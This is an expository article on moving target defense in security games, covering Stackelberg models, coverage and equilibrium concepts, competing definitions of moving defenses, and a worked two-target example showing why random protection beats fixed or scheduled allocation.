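# Moving target defense in security games

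## Security games and the terms needed to follow them

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few resources to protect everything, and an attacker, who chooses where to strike. The targets can be airport terminals, flights, harbour installations or machines on a computer network. Moving target defense means changing the protection or the system's set-up from one round to the next, so that an attacker cannot count on finding them unchanged. Researchers use security games to calculate whether such changes help and how much change is worthwhile.

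The model grew out of the Stackelberg game, which economists devised for markets in which one firm moves first. One player, the leader, chooses a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. Security researchers treat the defender as the leader because attackers can watch patrols and checkpoints before they act. In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began a trial of ARMOR, a program that solves such a game to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints. They extended it to bomb-sniffing dog patrols that November, as Pita, Jain and colleagues reported in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008). In October 2009, the US Federal Air Marshal Service began using a scheduler for its marshals' flights that Tsai, Rathi and colleagues (2009) had presented in *IRIS*. The US Coast Guard began scheduling patrols in the port of Boston the same way in April 2011, using a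 system that Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) described in *PROTECT*. Later papers mostly take their formal definition of a security game from *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009).

### Players, targets and payoffs

*Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of the model that suits moving defenses well. There are $K$ targets, and in each round of the game, called a stage, the defender protects one target and the attacker attacks one. In other versions, the defender has several guards.

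An allocation is the actual assignment of protection at one stage. In an example from Pita and colleagues, police put two checkpoints on routes 1 and 2 on Monday morning and on routes 1 and 3 on Tuesday morning, which makes two allocations at two stages. At Los Angeles, each time slot on each day was a stage, because ARMOR generated a separate game for each one, according to Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*. Laszka, Koutsoukos and Vorobeychik (2019) use the word differently in *Towards High-Resolution Multi-Stage Security Games*, where they call the basic model a "two-stage" game because the defender moves and then the attacker moves. Here, both moves together count as one stage.

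Each target $k$ carries four payoffs. A covered target is one with protection at the moment of the attack.

| | Target $k$ covered | Target $k$ uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender receives | $U_d^c(k)$ | $U_d^u(k)$ |
| Attacker receives | $U_a^c(k)$ | $U_a^u(k)$ |

Jain and colleagues give an example in which the defender receives 5 if the attacked target is covered and −20 if it is uncovered, while the attacker receives −10 and 30, respectively. These payoffs follow the usual assumption that covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Cheng and colleagues state this assumption only for the defender, as $U_d^c(k) > U_d^u(k)$.

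A second, more important assumption is that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether that target was covered. If an attack on terminal 1 succeeds, the loss is the same whether the guard was at terminal 2 or terminal 3. This makes large games manageable. Ten guards can cover a hundred targets in about 17 trillion ways, but the payoffs depend on only a hundred numbers, one for each target.

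The assumption that losses add up can be badly wrong for a computer network. *Proactive Network Defense with Game Theory* (Wang and Shroff, 2019) describes a 20-node network whose value is the sum of the squared sizes of its connected pieces, so the intact network is worth 400. Disabling either of two particular nodes lowers the value by 39. Disabling both splits the network and lowers the value by 238, whereas adding the separate losses would give 78. The defender's best plan protects that pair with probability 0.63 when calculated from the true losses, but only 0.34 when calculated from the added ones. Cheng and colleagues keep the simpler assumption, with one attack per stage on one of $K$ independent targets, and their results hold for systems that resemble that.

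### A game with two targets

The smallest interesting case has one guard and two targets, and the guard can protect only one target at each stage. If the attacker hits an unguarded target, the defender loses 3 for the first target or 1 for the second. An attack on a guarded target causes no loss. The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
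| Guard at target 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Guard at target 2 | −3 | 0 |

In the notation above, $U_d^u(1) = -3$, $U_d^u(2) = -1$, and both covered payoffs are 0. The attacker's payoffs are the negatives of these.

This is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Real security problems are seldom exactly zero-sum. Jain and colleagues point out that even an attacker whom the police catch may gain some publicity. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, add that some of the attacker's costs, such as the cost of mounting the attack, hardly matter to the defender. They also note that the games behind the deployed systems were not zero-sum. Shieh and colleagues did, however, use zero-sum payoffs in their tests on data from Boston.

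### Mixed strategies and best responses

The defender can choose an allocation at random. A mixed strategy is the probability distribution over allocations from which the defender draws. In the two-target game, tossing a fair coin to decide where to place the guard is a mixed strategy.

Coverage is the probability that a given target is protected at a stage. Under the coin toss it is 0.5 at each target. With a single guard, the coverages equal the probabilities in the mixed strategy, but with more guards the two differ. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets and two allocations, one covering targets 1 and 2 and the other covering targets 2 and 3. If the defender uses each allocation half the time, the coverages are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. They add up to 2 because each allocation protects two targets.

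Coverage is all that either player needs to work out what an attack is worth. If target $k$ has coverage $c_k$, an attack there gives the defender on average

$$c_k\,U_d^c(k) + (1 - c_k)\,U_d^u(k),$$

and the attacker's average has the same form. Against the coin toss, an attack on the first target gains the attacker 1.5 on average and an attack on the second gains 0.5.

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's strategy. The attacker's best response to the coin toss is therefore to attack the first target. The attacker does not need to randomise, because once the coverages are fixed, some single target is always at least as good as any mixture of targets.

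Human attackers may not always choose the best target. For the Coast Guard, Shieh and colleagues replaced the perfect best response with a "quantal response", in which the attacker picks target $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda G_k}$, where $G_k$ is the attacker's average payoff there. When $\lambda$ is zero, the attacker is equally likely to pick any target, and as $\lambda$ grows, the attacker becomes more likely to pick the best one. Against the coin toss, an attacker with $\lambda = 1$ would strike the first target about 73% of the time instead of always. Shieh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.5 for Boston after talking to Coast Guard experts, but acknowledged that choosing the value remains a complex issue.

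### Commitment

Commitment means that the defender (the leader) fixes a strategy in advance, so that the attacker (the follower) can learn it before acting. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) states the condition that the leader cannot backtrack. The leader may commit to a distribution over actions, in which case the follower learns the probabilities but not which action is drawn. For example, if the defender chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, the attacker knows that the coin is fair but not how it will land.

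Pita and colleagues use a small game that doesn't involve guards to show that a leader can benefit from revealing its strategy. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays A because it gives a higher payoff than B whatever the follower does. The follower anticipates this and plays C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to B, the follower switches to D and the leader gets 3. The leader does even better by committing to play A and B with equal probability. The follower then averages 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so it chooses D, and the leader averages 3.5.

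When the players move at the same time, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the same game. A leader who commits to a single action can do worse. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, such a leader always loses because the other player can choose the action that beats it.

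Attackers may not actually learn the defender's probabilities. Laszka and colleagues call the assumption that they do very strong, but defend it as a worst case, in the spirit of Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Korzhyk and colleagues consider attackers who strike without observing the defender, because surveillance is expensive or the guards are undercover. They found that the defender can often use the same strategy in both cases. If the attacker hits one target, and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of that group, then the best strategy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender loses nothing by planning for an attacker who watches.

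### Strong Stackelberg equilibrium

The standard solution of a security game is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender makes the best possible commitment, the attacker best-responds to it, and the attacker breaks ties between equally good targets in the defender's favor. Research on moving defenses has adopted this concept unchanged, including *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020) and later work by Cheng and colleagues.

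An example shows why the rule about ties is there, even though it looks like wishful thinking. Jain, An and Tambe (2012), in *Security Games Applied to Real-World*, give a game with two targets where the attacker receives 1 for attacking an uncovered target and −1 for attacking a covered one. If the first target is attacked, the defender receives 10 if it is covered and 0 if it is not. If the second is attacked, the defender receives 0 if it is covered and −10 if it is not. Suppose the defender has one guard. The attacker will choose the target with lower coverage, and the defender would much rather that were the first. The defender therefore wants to cover the first target as much as possible without driving the attacker to the second, which means coverage of 0.5 at each. The attacker is then indifferent between the targets, but an attack on the first gives the defender 5 on average, while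 an attack on the second gives −5.

Under the strong equilibrium, the defender's payoff is 5. The usual justification is that the defender can get close to 5 even without the tie rule. With coverage of 0.49 at the first target and 0.51 at the second, the attacker strictly prefers the first, and the defender averages 4.9. Without the tie rule, there would be no best commitment, because the defender could always find another that brings the average closer to 5.

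This defence justifies the equilibrium payoff better than the equilibrium strategy. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a single action or an unstable mixture, meaning that small deviations in the follower's response can upset it. In the example, a defender who plays the 0.5 and 0.5 mixture could lose 10 points if the attacker responds differently. The equilibrium is therefore a good estimate of what the defender can achieve, but a poor strategy to follow exactly.

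In a zero-sum game, it does not matter how the attacker breaks ties, because two targets that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues also note that in these games the Nash and strong Stackelberg solutions give the same answer as the strategy of making one's worst case as good as possible. The guard with two targets can therefore use any of these solution concepts and get the same result.

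### Playing the game repeatedly

The games described so far are played once. In a repeated game, the same defender and attacker play a series of stages, and each can take earlier stages into account. The defender's strategy becomes a rule for choosing the next allocation, which may depend on what has happened before. For example, the defender might toss a fair coin every time, or guard whichever target the attacker struck last. The defender now commits to the whole rule. Cheng and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that defenders tend to leave a strategy unchanged once they have deployed it, which gives a patient attacker time to study it.

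The players also need a way to combine their payoffs over time. Cheng and colleagues use the long-run average, which is the limit of the average payoff per stage as the number of stages grows. Laszka and colleagues discount payoffs, multiplying the payoff at stage $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later payoffs count for less. They do this because an attacker would rather steal data sooner than later.

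The two methods can rank the same events differently. Suppose an attacker in the two-target game gains 3, 0, 1 and 0 over four stages, numbered from 0. The average is 1, and it is still 1 if the gains come in the order 0, 1, 0 and 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, however, the first sequence is worth 3.81 and the second about 3.09. The difference is greater over an infinite run, because any finite number of early losses has no effect on the average. Averaging is reasonable for a defender who faces steady small raids, but much less so for one whom a single early break-in could ruin.

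Repetition also makes the solution harder to find. For a single stage, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the solution to a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Cheng and colleagues explain that in the repeated game the problem also becomes non-convex, so a search can settle on a strategy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. They add that the computing time may grow exponentially with the number of targets.

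## What moving target defense means

The term "moving target defense" comes from computer security, where attackers have as long as they need to study a system that seldom changes. According to *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), a US government research programme promoted the idea of changing systems continually to remove that advantage in 2009. Researchers then applied the term to many different techniques, and *Towards a Theory of Moving Target Defense* (Zhuang, DeLoach and Ou) notes that it had no standard definition.

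In security games, moving target defense can mean moving protection or moving the configuration. A defender moves protection by shifting guards or detectors among targets that stay the same, as airport patrols do. A defender moves the configuration by changing the target itself, as when a server switches to a new address every hour. The two require different mathematics because the defender wants to match the attacker's choice of where to strike in the first case and avoid it in the second.

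### Moving protection

Cheng and colleagues define a strategy for moving protection as a set of probabilities $\pi_d(k \mid d, a)$. Each one is the probability that the defender protects target $k$ now, given that it protected target $d$ and the attacker struck target $a$ at the previous stage.

Suppose there are three targets, the guard was at target 1 and the attack came at target 2. The defender might set

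$$\pi_d(1 \mid 1,2) = 0.2, \qquad \pi_d(2 \mid 1,2) = 0.7, \qquad \pi_d(3 \mid 1,2) = 0.1,$$

so that the guard will probably move to the target that was just attacked. A complete strategy needs a list like this for every pair of previous actions. With 4 targets there are 16 pairs, and the defender has 48 probabilities to choose, since the last one in each list follows from the others. With 10 targets there are 900.

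This is a memory-one strategy, which depends on what both players did at the previous stage. It has two simpler special cases. If all the lists are the same, the strategy is memoryless, like tossing the same coin at every stage. If the lists depend on $d$ but not on $a$, it is a Markov strategy, which depends only on where the guard was. Using $a$ as well gives the defender some influence over what different attacks earn in the long run.

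The formula also allows $\pi_d(d \mid d, a) = 1$ for every $d$ and $a$, so the guard never moves. Cheng and colleagues call $\pi_d$ a moving target defense strategy because it shifts protection over the stages, but in this case it doesn't.

Defenders can also move protection around inside a computer network. Running every intrusion detector on every machine would slow the network down, so some defenders run a few detectors and keep changing which machines they watch. With two detectors and ten machines, a defender can choose from 45 pairs of machines to watch. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) compares this to patrolling airports and wildlife sanctuaries.

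### Moving the configuration

*A Theory for Understanding and Quantifying Moving Target Defense* (Zhuang, 2015) gives a full formal account of changing configurations. It begins with configuration parameters, features of a system that can take different values, such as its address, its operating system or a user's password. A configuration state assigns a value to each parameter.

Some states are useless or forbidden. In one of Zhuang's examples, the login system at Kansas State University, a state consists of a username and a password, such as "john" and "Abc1234". The university requires passwords of at least ten characters, so this state violates a policy. Another example is a military planning website that relies on several databases. Disconnecting a database would protect it from thieves, but the website could no longer do its job. A valid state meets every policy and operational goal,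 and "configuration" here means a valid state.

An adaptation is a sequence of actions that takes the system from its current state to a valid one. Zhuang then defines a moving target defense system as

$$\Sigma = \langle \Gamma, G, P \rangle, \qquad \Gamma = (S, \Lambda, \tau), \qquad \tau : S \times \Lambda \to S.$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $\Lambda$ is the set of actions, and $\tau$ gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state. $G$ contains the system's goals, including its security goals, and $P$ contains its policies.

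This definition lists what a system could do, so, as with the permanent guard, it doesn't guarantee any movement. A server whose administrator could change its address but never does still has states, actions, goals and policies. In the accompanying explanation, Zhuang adds the missing condition that the system adapts its own configuration while it is running.

The number of valid states measures how much room the defender has to move, but the attacker may have to search a larger set. In one of Zhuang's examples, a network has 256 possible addresses and a policy restricts the target to those from 100 to 255, leaving 156 valid addresses. An attacker who knows the policy needs to search only those, while one who doesn't must search all 256.

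### Shifting the attack surface

A system can change a great deal without becoming harder to attack. In a chapter of *Moving Target Defense II* (Jajodia, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013), Pratyusa Manadhata offers a way to identify which changes remove something an attacker could use.

A system's attack surface consists of the resources an attacker can use against it: the methods (routines in the code) that receive or send data, the channels through which outsiders connect, and shared data such as files and cookies. Each resource contributes to the attack surface according to the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort needed to gain access. For example, a method that runs with administrator privileges contributes more than the same method with ordinary privileges.

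The attack surface shifts if at least one resource disappears or contributes less than before. If $R_o$ is the old set of resources and $R_n$ the new one, the size of the shift is

$$\Delta AS = |R_o \setminus R_n| + |\{r \in R_o \cap R_n : r_o \succ r_n\}|.$$

The first term counts the resources that are no longer part of the surface, and the second counts those that remain but contribute less to it. The notation $r_o \succ r_n$ means that resource $r$ contributed more to the old surface than to the new one.

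For example, a website might have a login page, an upload page and an administration tool with full privileges. If the defender removes the upload page, gives the tool ordinary privileges and adds a search page, the shift is 2, one for the upload page and one for the tool. The search page adds nothing to the shift, although it may make new attacks possible.

Manadhata proves that whenever the attack surface shifts, at least one potential attack stops working. A "potential attack" here is any sequence of actions in which the system takes in or sends out data, so the one that stops working may never have been dangerous.

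Manadhata also ranks the ways of changing an attack surface. The first choice is to disable or restrict features without adding any. The second is to replace old features with new ones, preferably so that the total attack surface shrinks. Adding features without removing any ranks last and doesn't count as a shift, since every old attack still works. The first choice is ordinary hardening, though, and a defender can't repeat it forever because the system would run out of features. To keep shifting the surface, the defender must eventually bring some features back. Manadhata accepts that a change that enlarges the surface slightly may still be attractive if the shift is large.

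### What to move, how and when

Most researchers describe a moving defense by answering three questions. Sengupta and colleagues write the answers as a triple $\langle M, T, C \rangle$:

- $C$ is the set of configurations, which settles what to move.
- $T$ is the timing function, which settles when to move.
- $M$ is the movement function, which settles how to move by choosing the next configuration from the history of earlier ones.

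For a server that switches among three operating systems, $C$ contains the three systems, $T$ might specify a switch every minute, and $M$ might select the next system at random.

The triple also describes moving protection, though not quite exactly. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, $C$ contains the guard's $K$ positions, $T$ requires a choice at every stage, and $M$ is $\pi_d$. However, $\pi_d$ depends on the attacker's last action, whereas Sengupta and colleagues define $M$ using only the defender's past configurations.

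Researchers disagree about whether $M$ has to be random. Sengupta and colleagues require randomness, arguing that an attacker would eventually learn a fixed pattern. Zhuang says there are good arguments for random choice but doesn't make it part of the definition. In Zhuang's theory, even a rule that picks one particular state with probability 1 counts as "randomization". A server that goes through its addresses in a fixed order is therefore a moving target defense for Zhuang but not for Sengupta and colleagues.

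"How to move" can also refer to the type of operation, which Cho and colleagues divide into three. Shuffling rearranges settings such as addresses, diversity uses different implementations of the same function, and redundancy provides several copies of a component. Only shuffling necessarily involves movement. A company that runs Windows on half its machines and Linux on the other half, and never changes them, has diversity but no moving defense in the sense of the triple, because $T$ never triggers a switch. In Zhuang's terms, diversity is the number of valid states a defender can move between.

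Diversity can protect a system without movement. In N-variant execution, the defender runs several versions of a program at once and treats any disagreement between them as a sign of an attack. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) describes this technique as closely related to moving target defense. That seems right, since both use a set of alternatives, though N-variant execution runs them side by side instead of in turn.

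Cho and colleagues classify moving target defenses by when they move. Proactive defenses move on a schedule with fixed or random intervals, reactive defenses move after an alert, and hybrid defenses do both.

### Matching and missing

When the defender moves protection between targets, an attack succeeds if the attacker chooses an unprotected target, but when the defender changes the system's configuration, it succeeds if the attacker chooses the configuration in use. Having more options therefore helps the attacker in the first case and the defender in the second.

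Suppose one guard protects one of $K$ equally valuable targets, chosen uniformly at random. Whichever target the attacker picks, the guard is there with probability $1/K$, so the attack succeeds with probability $(K-1)/K$. Now suppose a server uses one of $K$ configurations, also chosen uniformly at random, and each attack works against exactly one of them. The attacker has to prepare for one configuration, so the attack succeeds with probability $1/K$.

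An attack on one of four airport terminals protected by a single guard succeeds 75% of the time, while an attack on a server that switches among four operating systems succeeds 25% of the time. Going from four options to ten raises the attack's success rate at the airport and lowers it on the server.

| Number of options | Attack succeeds when protection moves | Attack succeeds when the configuration moves |
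|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |

Extra targets hurt the defender because the same guard has more to protect. More guards would help, since $m$ guards on separate targets reduce the attacker's chance of success to $(K-m)/K$, but with ten targets the defender would need nine guards to reduce it to 10%.

Extra configurations help only if they differ in which attacks work against them. If an attack works against $j$ of the $K$ configurations, it succeeds with probability $j/K$. When five of ten configurations share a flaw, an attack that exploits it has a 50% chance of success. With four configurations that have no flaws in common, an attack that works against one of them has a 25% chance. Sengupta and colleagues note that research on moving defenses often assumes that no single attack works against several configurations.

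The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't tell which configuration is in use. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* argues that researchers have seldom examined this assumption formally, and that a system's observable behavior, such as its timing on the network, may reveal the configuration. If it does, the attacker can choose the right attack every time, however many configurations there are.

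A single blind attempt has the same $1/K$ chance of success if the defender picks a configuration at random once and keeps it secret, so the figure doesn't show any benefit from continuing to move. Changing the configuration again helps when an attacker can probe the system and learn from the results, and the benefit depends on how fast the attacker learns.

With only two options, as in the game with one guard and two targets, the two games are the same up to relabeling, because missing one option means matching the other. With three or more options, no relabeling turns one game into the other, because a single guard stops only one of the $K$ possible attacks, while a configuration vulnerable to one attack stops all the others.

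Cheng and colleagues introduce moving target defense as including both protection and configurations, but their model assumes that the defender does better when the attacked target is covered, which means when the choices match. For configurations, the defender does better when the choices differ. With three or more options, their theorems therefore cover only moving protection, and applying them to configurations would require new proofs.

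### Borderline cases

The definitions agree about a patrol that picks a new route every day or a server that keeps changing its address at random, but they often disagree about less typical defenses. The table applies three of the definitions to some of these. It omits the definition from Cheng and colleagues because that one covers only the movement of guards among targets, so only the ferries could qualify.

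| Case | Zhuang | Manadhata | Sengupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory layout randomised once at start-up | If restarts count as moves | No | If restarts count as moves |
| Password changed on a fixed date | Yes | No | If the new password is unpredictable |
| Patch after a detected attack | Formally, yes | If it removes or restricts a feature | No |
| Decoys that stay in place | No | No | No |
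| Decoys that rotate | Yes | Yes | If the rotation is random |
| Ferries with escort boats | Escorts yes, ferries doubtful | Does not apply | Escorts, if they move at random |

Many operating systems load a program at random memory addresses, so an attacker cannot know in advance where to find a particular piece of code. If the layout changes only when the program starts, whether the target moves depends on what counts as the system. A single run has one layout throughout, but a machine that restarts the program every night gets a new layout each time. Neither case is a moving target defense under Manadhata's definition, because the program keeps the same methods, channels and data, with the same privileges and access rights.

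Excluding memory layout randomisation from moving target defense would be awkward. Cho and colleagues describe a survey by Farris and Cybenko that reached 120 cyber-defense experts and covered 39 moving target techniques, and this one was among the best on cost and effectiveness. It seems more sensible to call it a moving target defense that moves rarely, and to treat the long wait between restarts as a weakness.

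Kansas State requires students to change their passwords every 180 days, which Zhuang uses as an example of moving between configurations. Sengupta and colleagues also allow constant intervals, but they care whether an attacker could predict the new value. A student who goes from "Spring-2026" to "Autumn-2026" has changed the configuration in a way an attacker could guess. By Manadhata's measure, nothing has changed, because the login page is still there and requires the same access rights. This is a shortcoming of the measure, since a stolen copy of the old password would no longer work.

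A patch that a running system installs automatically meets Zhuang's formal definition because it takes the system from one state to another. Yet Zhuang separately describes automatic patching in response to alerts as "adaptive hardening" and contrasts it with moving target defense. A patch is supposed to remove a flaw permanently, with no return to the earlier state, whereas a moving defense may leave the flaw in place and make it hard to exploit in time. Sengupta and colleagues accept defenses that switch after an alert, but they would exclude a patch because nothing about the new state is random. For Manadhata, the answer depends on whether the patch shifts the attack surface. Disabling a vulnerable feature does, but correcting a bug inside an otherwise unchanged feature does not.

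**Decoys.** A honeypot is a decoy system that a defender sets up to attract attackers. Adding one leaves the real systems unchanged, so every attack that worked on them still works, and the attack surface as Manadhata defines it has not shifted. If the defender later replaces the honeypot with another, the surface does shift under that definition, because a resource has disappeared. But the attacker has lost only a decoy, so counting all resources equally can mislead. Cho and colleagues count decoys as moving target defense only when the defender uses them to change the attack surface, such as by deploying different decoys at different times.

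Decoys also raise the question of whether moving target defense is a form of deception. Cho and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, it isn't, because a moving system does not give the attacker false information. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, say it is, because their definition of deception includes preventing someone from forming a true belief. A server that keeps changing its address does this without giving out false information. The disagreement is mostly about how to define deception. Both groups accept that moving hides the truth and that a honeypot creates a false belief, which is why Pawlick and colleagues put honeypots in a separate category.

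*Protecting Moving Targets with Multiple Mobile Resources* (Fang, Jiang and Tambe, 2013) studies how escort boats should protect ferries. The ferries move, but a ferry that keeps to a public timetable is as easy to find as a building. *A graph-theoretic approach to protect static and moving targets from adversaries* (Dickerson, Simari and colleagues, 2010) considers a similar case, a parade on a widely known route. This kind of movement gives the defender another problem to solve without hiding the target.

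Zhuang's formal definition doesn't mention the purpose of a change, so it also covers a ferry crossing a harbor. One of Zhuang's own examples is a fighter pilot dodging a missile, where the aircraft's position is part of its state and its maneuvers are the actions. A ferry's position and maneuvers can be described the same way. But the pilot moves in order to be hard to hit, and Zhuang does say elsewhere that the central problem is to choose states that make the attacker's job harder. A ferry that changed its route unpredictably to avoid attack would meet that criterion.

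If the escort boats switch between ferries, they move protection in the same way as police at an airport, whom Zhuang also counts as an example of moving target defense. The formula from Cheng and colleagues would cover a single escort if one divided the crossing into stages and had the boat protect one ferry in each. Fang and colleagues instead let the players choose from a continuous set of strategies, because the value of an escort's position changes as the ferries move.

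## Fixed, scheduled and random protection compared

The game with one guard and two targets, where an unguarded hit costs 3 at the first target and 1 at the second, is small enough to solve completely. The defender can choose from four classes of strategy:

- A fixed allocation keeps the guard in one place.
- A schedule moves the guard in an order settled in advance.
- A memoryless strategy draws the guard's place afresh at every stage, always with the same probabilities.
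- A history-dependent strategy draws at random with probabilities that depend on earlier stages. Markov and memory-one strategies belong to this class.

The table gives the average loss per stage against an attacker who knows the defender's strategy and best-responds to it. The attacker also knows where the guard has been, because with only two targets the result of each attack reveals the guard's position.

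| Strategy | Class | Average loss per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Guard always at target 1 | Fixed allocation | 1 |
| Guard at target 1 for three stages in four, in a known order | Schedule | 1.5 |
| Strict alternation | Schedule | 2 |
| Fresh draw with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 | Memoryless | 0.75 |
| The same draw, but never more than three stages running at target 1 | History-dependent | 1.10 |

### Fixed allocations and schedules

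A guard who always stays at the first target leaves the second open, so the attacker gains 1 at every stage. If the guard always stayed at the second target, the defender would lose 3 per stage, so the first target is the better place for a guard who never moves.

Suppose the defender instead follows a four-stage cycle, with the guard at the first target for three stages and at the second for one. The attacker strikes the second target three times, gaining 1 each time, and then strikes the first target once, gaining 3. The average is

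$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 3}{4} = 1.5.$$

Under strict alternation, the attacker gains 1 and 3 in turn, which averages 2. In general, if the guard spends a fraction $f$ of the stages at the first target, in an order the attacker knows, the defender loses an average of $f + 3(1-f) = 3 - 2f$ per stage. This loss is smallest when $f = 1$, which means the guard never moves.

Moving predictably is worse for the defender here than not moving at all, because the attacker knows when each visit to the second target will expose the more valuable one. If the two targets were equally valuable, the defender would lose as much with a known schedule as by staying still. The schedule could never reduce the loss, because the attacker always knows the current allocation, and against such an attacker no allocation is better than the best fixed one.

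Keeping the schedule secret helps only briefly. If the defender starts the four-stage cycle at a random point, the attacker initially knows only that the guard is at the first target with probability 3/4. If the guard is there, three starting points remain possible, and one of them puts the guard at the second target next. Attacking the first target at the next stage therefore gains $3 \times 1/3 = 1$ on average. After two sightings in a row at the first target, the same attack gains 1.5 on average, and after three the attacker is certain where the guard will go. If the guard strictly alternates between the targets, the attacker needs only one sighting to be certain.

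### A fresh draw at every stage

Now let the defender draw the guard's place at random at each stage, choosing the first target with probability $p$. An attack on the first target gains $3(1-p)$ on average, and an attack on the second gains $p$. The attacker will choose whichever is larger. Raising $p$ lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the defender does best by making them equal:

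$$3(1-p) = p, \qquad p = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

Either attack then gains 0.75.

The four-stage cycle and this draw put the guard at the first target equally often, but the defender loses half as much with the draw. This is entirely because the attacker doesn't know at which stages the guard will be away.

The defender has to keep drawing the guard's position at random. If the defender drew it once with the same probabilities and then left the guard in place, the defender would still lose 0.75 on average in the first stage. After that, the attacker would know the guard's position and gain 1 per stage with probability 3/4 or 3 per stage with probability 1/4, an average of 1.5.

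How well random movement works also depends on the probabilities. With a fair coin, the defender loses 1.5 per stage, twice as much as with the best probabilities. Random movement beats a permanent guard at the first target only if $p$ is between 2/3 and 1. Many moving defenses nevertheless choose uniformly among their options, which, as Sengupta and colleagues point out, implicitly assumes that the payoffs are symmetric. They also describe a scheme by Thompson and colleagues that rotates operating systems by choosing uniformly among all except the one now running. Ruling out a repeat makes the next choice easier to guess. With four systems, an attacker who knows the last one has a one in three chance of guessing the next, instead of one in four. With two systems, the scheme always alternates between them.

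Random movement has the same advantage when the defender wants to avoid the attacker's choice instead of matching it. Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2021), in *Repeated Games with Switching Costs*, give an example in which a defender hides in one of three places and loses 1, 2 or 3 if the attacker looks in the right one. Always hiding where the loss is smallest means losing 1 per stage, and going round all three places in a known order means losing an average of 2. If moving carries no penalty, the best strategy is to choose a place at random each stage, with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The average loss is then 6/11, or about 0.55, wherever the attacker looks. A uniform draw could lose an average of 1, no better than staying put.

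### Why no strategy does better

No defender strategy can bring the loss below 0.75 in the two-target game. The proof uses an attacker who, at each stage, strikes the first target with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4, independently of everything that has happened before.

Take any defense, however complicated, and any history of earlier stages. At the present stage, the defense gives some probability $q$ that the guard is at the first target. The attacker's draw is independent of the guard's position, so the attacker gains on average

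$$\tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 3(1-q) + \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot q = 0.75 - 0.75q + 0.75q = 0.75.$$

The probability $q$ cancels out, so the attacker gains 0.75 on average at this stage whatever the history. The same reasoning applies to every other stage. The average stays at 0.75 even if the defender follows a schedule or studies a complete record of past attacks. Discounting later stages does not change it either, because any weighted average of 0.75s is 0.75.

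An attacker who best-responds gains at least as much as one who ignores the defender. Therefore, no defense can hold a best-responding attacker below 0.75, and the fresh draw with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 holds the attacker to exactly 0.75. It does the same against attackers who use elaborate strategies. If an attacker strikes the first target with probability $r$ at some stage, the average gain is $r \cdot 3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} + (1-r) \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} = 0.75$ for any $r$.

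Attacks with equal averages can still carry different risks. An attacker who always strikes the first target takes 3 in about one stage out of four, while one who always strikes the second takes 1 in about three stages out of four.

The defender loses more by departing from the best probabilities whenever the attacker can predict the departure, because the larger of $3(1-q)$ and $q$ is above 0.75 for every $q$ other than 3/4. Even an adjustment that looks natural, such as breaking up long runs at one target, can therefore be harmful. A guard who follows the random draw stays at the first target for four stages at a time on average. Suppose a supervisor instead sends the guard to the second target after any three stages in a row at the first. About 15% of all stages would then be forced moves, and the attacker would gain 3 at each of them. The average loss would rise to 1.10, which is more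 than if the guard always stayed at the first target.

A guard's tendency to stay put also helps the attacker. Suppose a guard stays at the first target with probability 5/6 after a stage there, and returns to it with probability 1/2 after a stage at the second. In the long run this guard still spends three quarters of the time at the first target. But an attacker who knows the guard's last position can strike the other target, gaining 5/6 on average after the guard was at the first target and 1.5 after the guard was at the second. The attacker's overall average gain is $\tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 1.5 = 1$, the same as against a guard who never moves.

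In this game, then, the allocation should keep changing from stage to stage, but the probabilities should not.

### The general result

The same is true of every zero-sum game that players repeat without any carry-over between stages. Laraki and Sorin write in *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games* that, for a fixed zero-sum game, "repetition adds nothing". Players can use their best single-stage strategies at every stage, and the average payoff is the same as if they played once.

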